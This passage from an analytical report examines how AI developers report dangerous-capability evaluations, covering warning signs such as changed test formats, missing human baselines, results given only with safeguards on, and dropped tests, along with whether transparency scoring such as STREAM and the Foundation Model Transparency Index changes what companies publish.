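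The evidence on independent checking is more convincing. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of those gaps would be due to chance, because the 5% cut-off ignores sampling error. Still, a reviewer who finds only one source for a score should be less sure of it.

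The database has a detailed view for researchers and a plain one for policymakers. In the plain view, a missing setting appears as a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Unlike STREAM, the database gives no grades or rankings.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual audit that ranks developers, found that companies tend to disclose the results of capability and risk tests but are less open about methods, the role of third parties, and the overlap between training data and test questions. Across the three audits, the most consistent gap is in reporting how the evaluator ran the test. Without this information, readers can conclude little from a low score.

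### Warning signs

Changing a test's format can hide progress. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which looked like no improvement. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the report alone would have missed this nine-point gain. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report.

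When a test has changed, the reviewer should check whether the developer reran its older models on the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports new scores for an earlier model on tests of forbidden content, and warns that scores in older system cards generally aren't comparable. Even then, the older model tested may differ from the one launched, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each model.

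Without a human baseline, a strong model can look ordinary. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed modest gains on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts took the harder version. Comparisons with rival models can also mislead. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that used outdated scores for competitors.

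Reporting results only with safeguards on is another warning sign, as the flawed entry illustrates. Phrases such as "the released model" or "the production version" may mean that safeguards were on. The reviewer should look for the number of refusals and a second score without safeguards. If the report gives neither, a low score can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

Dropped tests are easy to miss, so it helps to compare the new report's list of tests with the previous report's. There may be a good reason for a change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* explains that the company had added harder tests of forbidden content because models were doing too well on the old ones. But if a developer drops a test of a dangerous ability, the report should give the last score, the reason for the change and the replacement. A test that disappears without comment just after a bad result is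 more suspicious.

Reports sometimes omit a whole category of risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the dangerous-capability tests of eight developers and noted that Anthropic prioritised biology for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no tests of chemical risk. Scoring a report with STREAM would not reveal this gap, because STREAM covers only the tests in the report. A reviewer therefore has to start from a list of the risks the report should cover.

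### Whether scoring rewards form over substance

A company that cares about its total score will raise it in the easiest ways, such as explaining in a sentence why nobody checked the grader. The total can also look respectable in a headline even when the report's conclusion is wrong, as it would for the flawed laboratory entry.

But the same entry also shows why a report's form matters. Readers can see the faulty threshold and wide interval only because the developer reported them. If the entry had contained only the score and the conclusion, it would have been harder to refute. Scoring is still a good way to find missing details.

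Some of the harm comes from adding the grades into a total. A reviewer can publish the grade and a reason for each criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, and leave out the total. This makes the review less eye-catching, but it lets the developer dispute a particular grade and lets readers see whether a zero matters. Regulators should be especially wary of requiring a minimum total, because a developer could meet it while omitting the one fact that would undermine its claim.

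### Do scores change what companies publish?

The longest record comes from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose stated aim is to increase transparency by measuring it. It covers far more than evaluations, including whether developers disclose what they pay the workers who prepare their data.

| Edition | Developers | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
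| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised | 40 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored developers on the same indicators as the first edition, six months later, and the average rose by 21 points. Greater openness may not account for all of the rise, because four more developers took part and the team had changed how it gathered information. There was also no comparison group of unscored companies.

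The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls it a decline but acknowledges that the indicators had changed. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, despite two years of public scores. Both fell by much more than the average, so stricter indicators probably don't explain all of it.

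The index suggests that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. It bases this on the five Frontier Model Forum members it scored, which all finished in the middle. If so, public scores may discourage the worst secrecy without producing very good reports. Five companies are too few to settle this, and Stanford HAI puts more weight on how much each company chooses to value transparency.

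There is no evidence on whether STREAM improves reports, because its only published audit covers reports that came before it. Someone could score the same three companies' 2026 reports and compare the scores with the audit's, criterion by criterion. Any improvement might be due to California's disclosure law, which took effect in between, rather than to STREAM. Improvement on items that STREAM includes but the law doesn't require, such as a sample question or the token limit, would be stronger evidence that STREAM helped.
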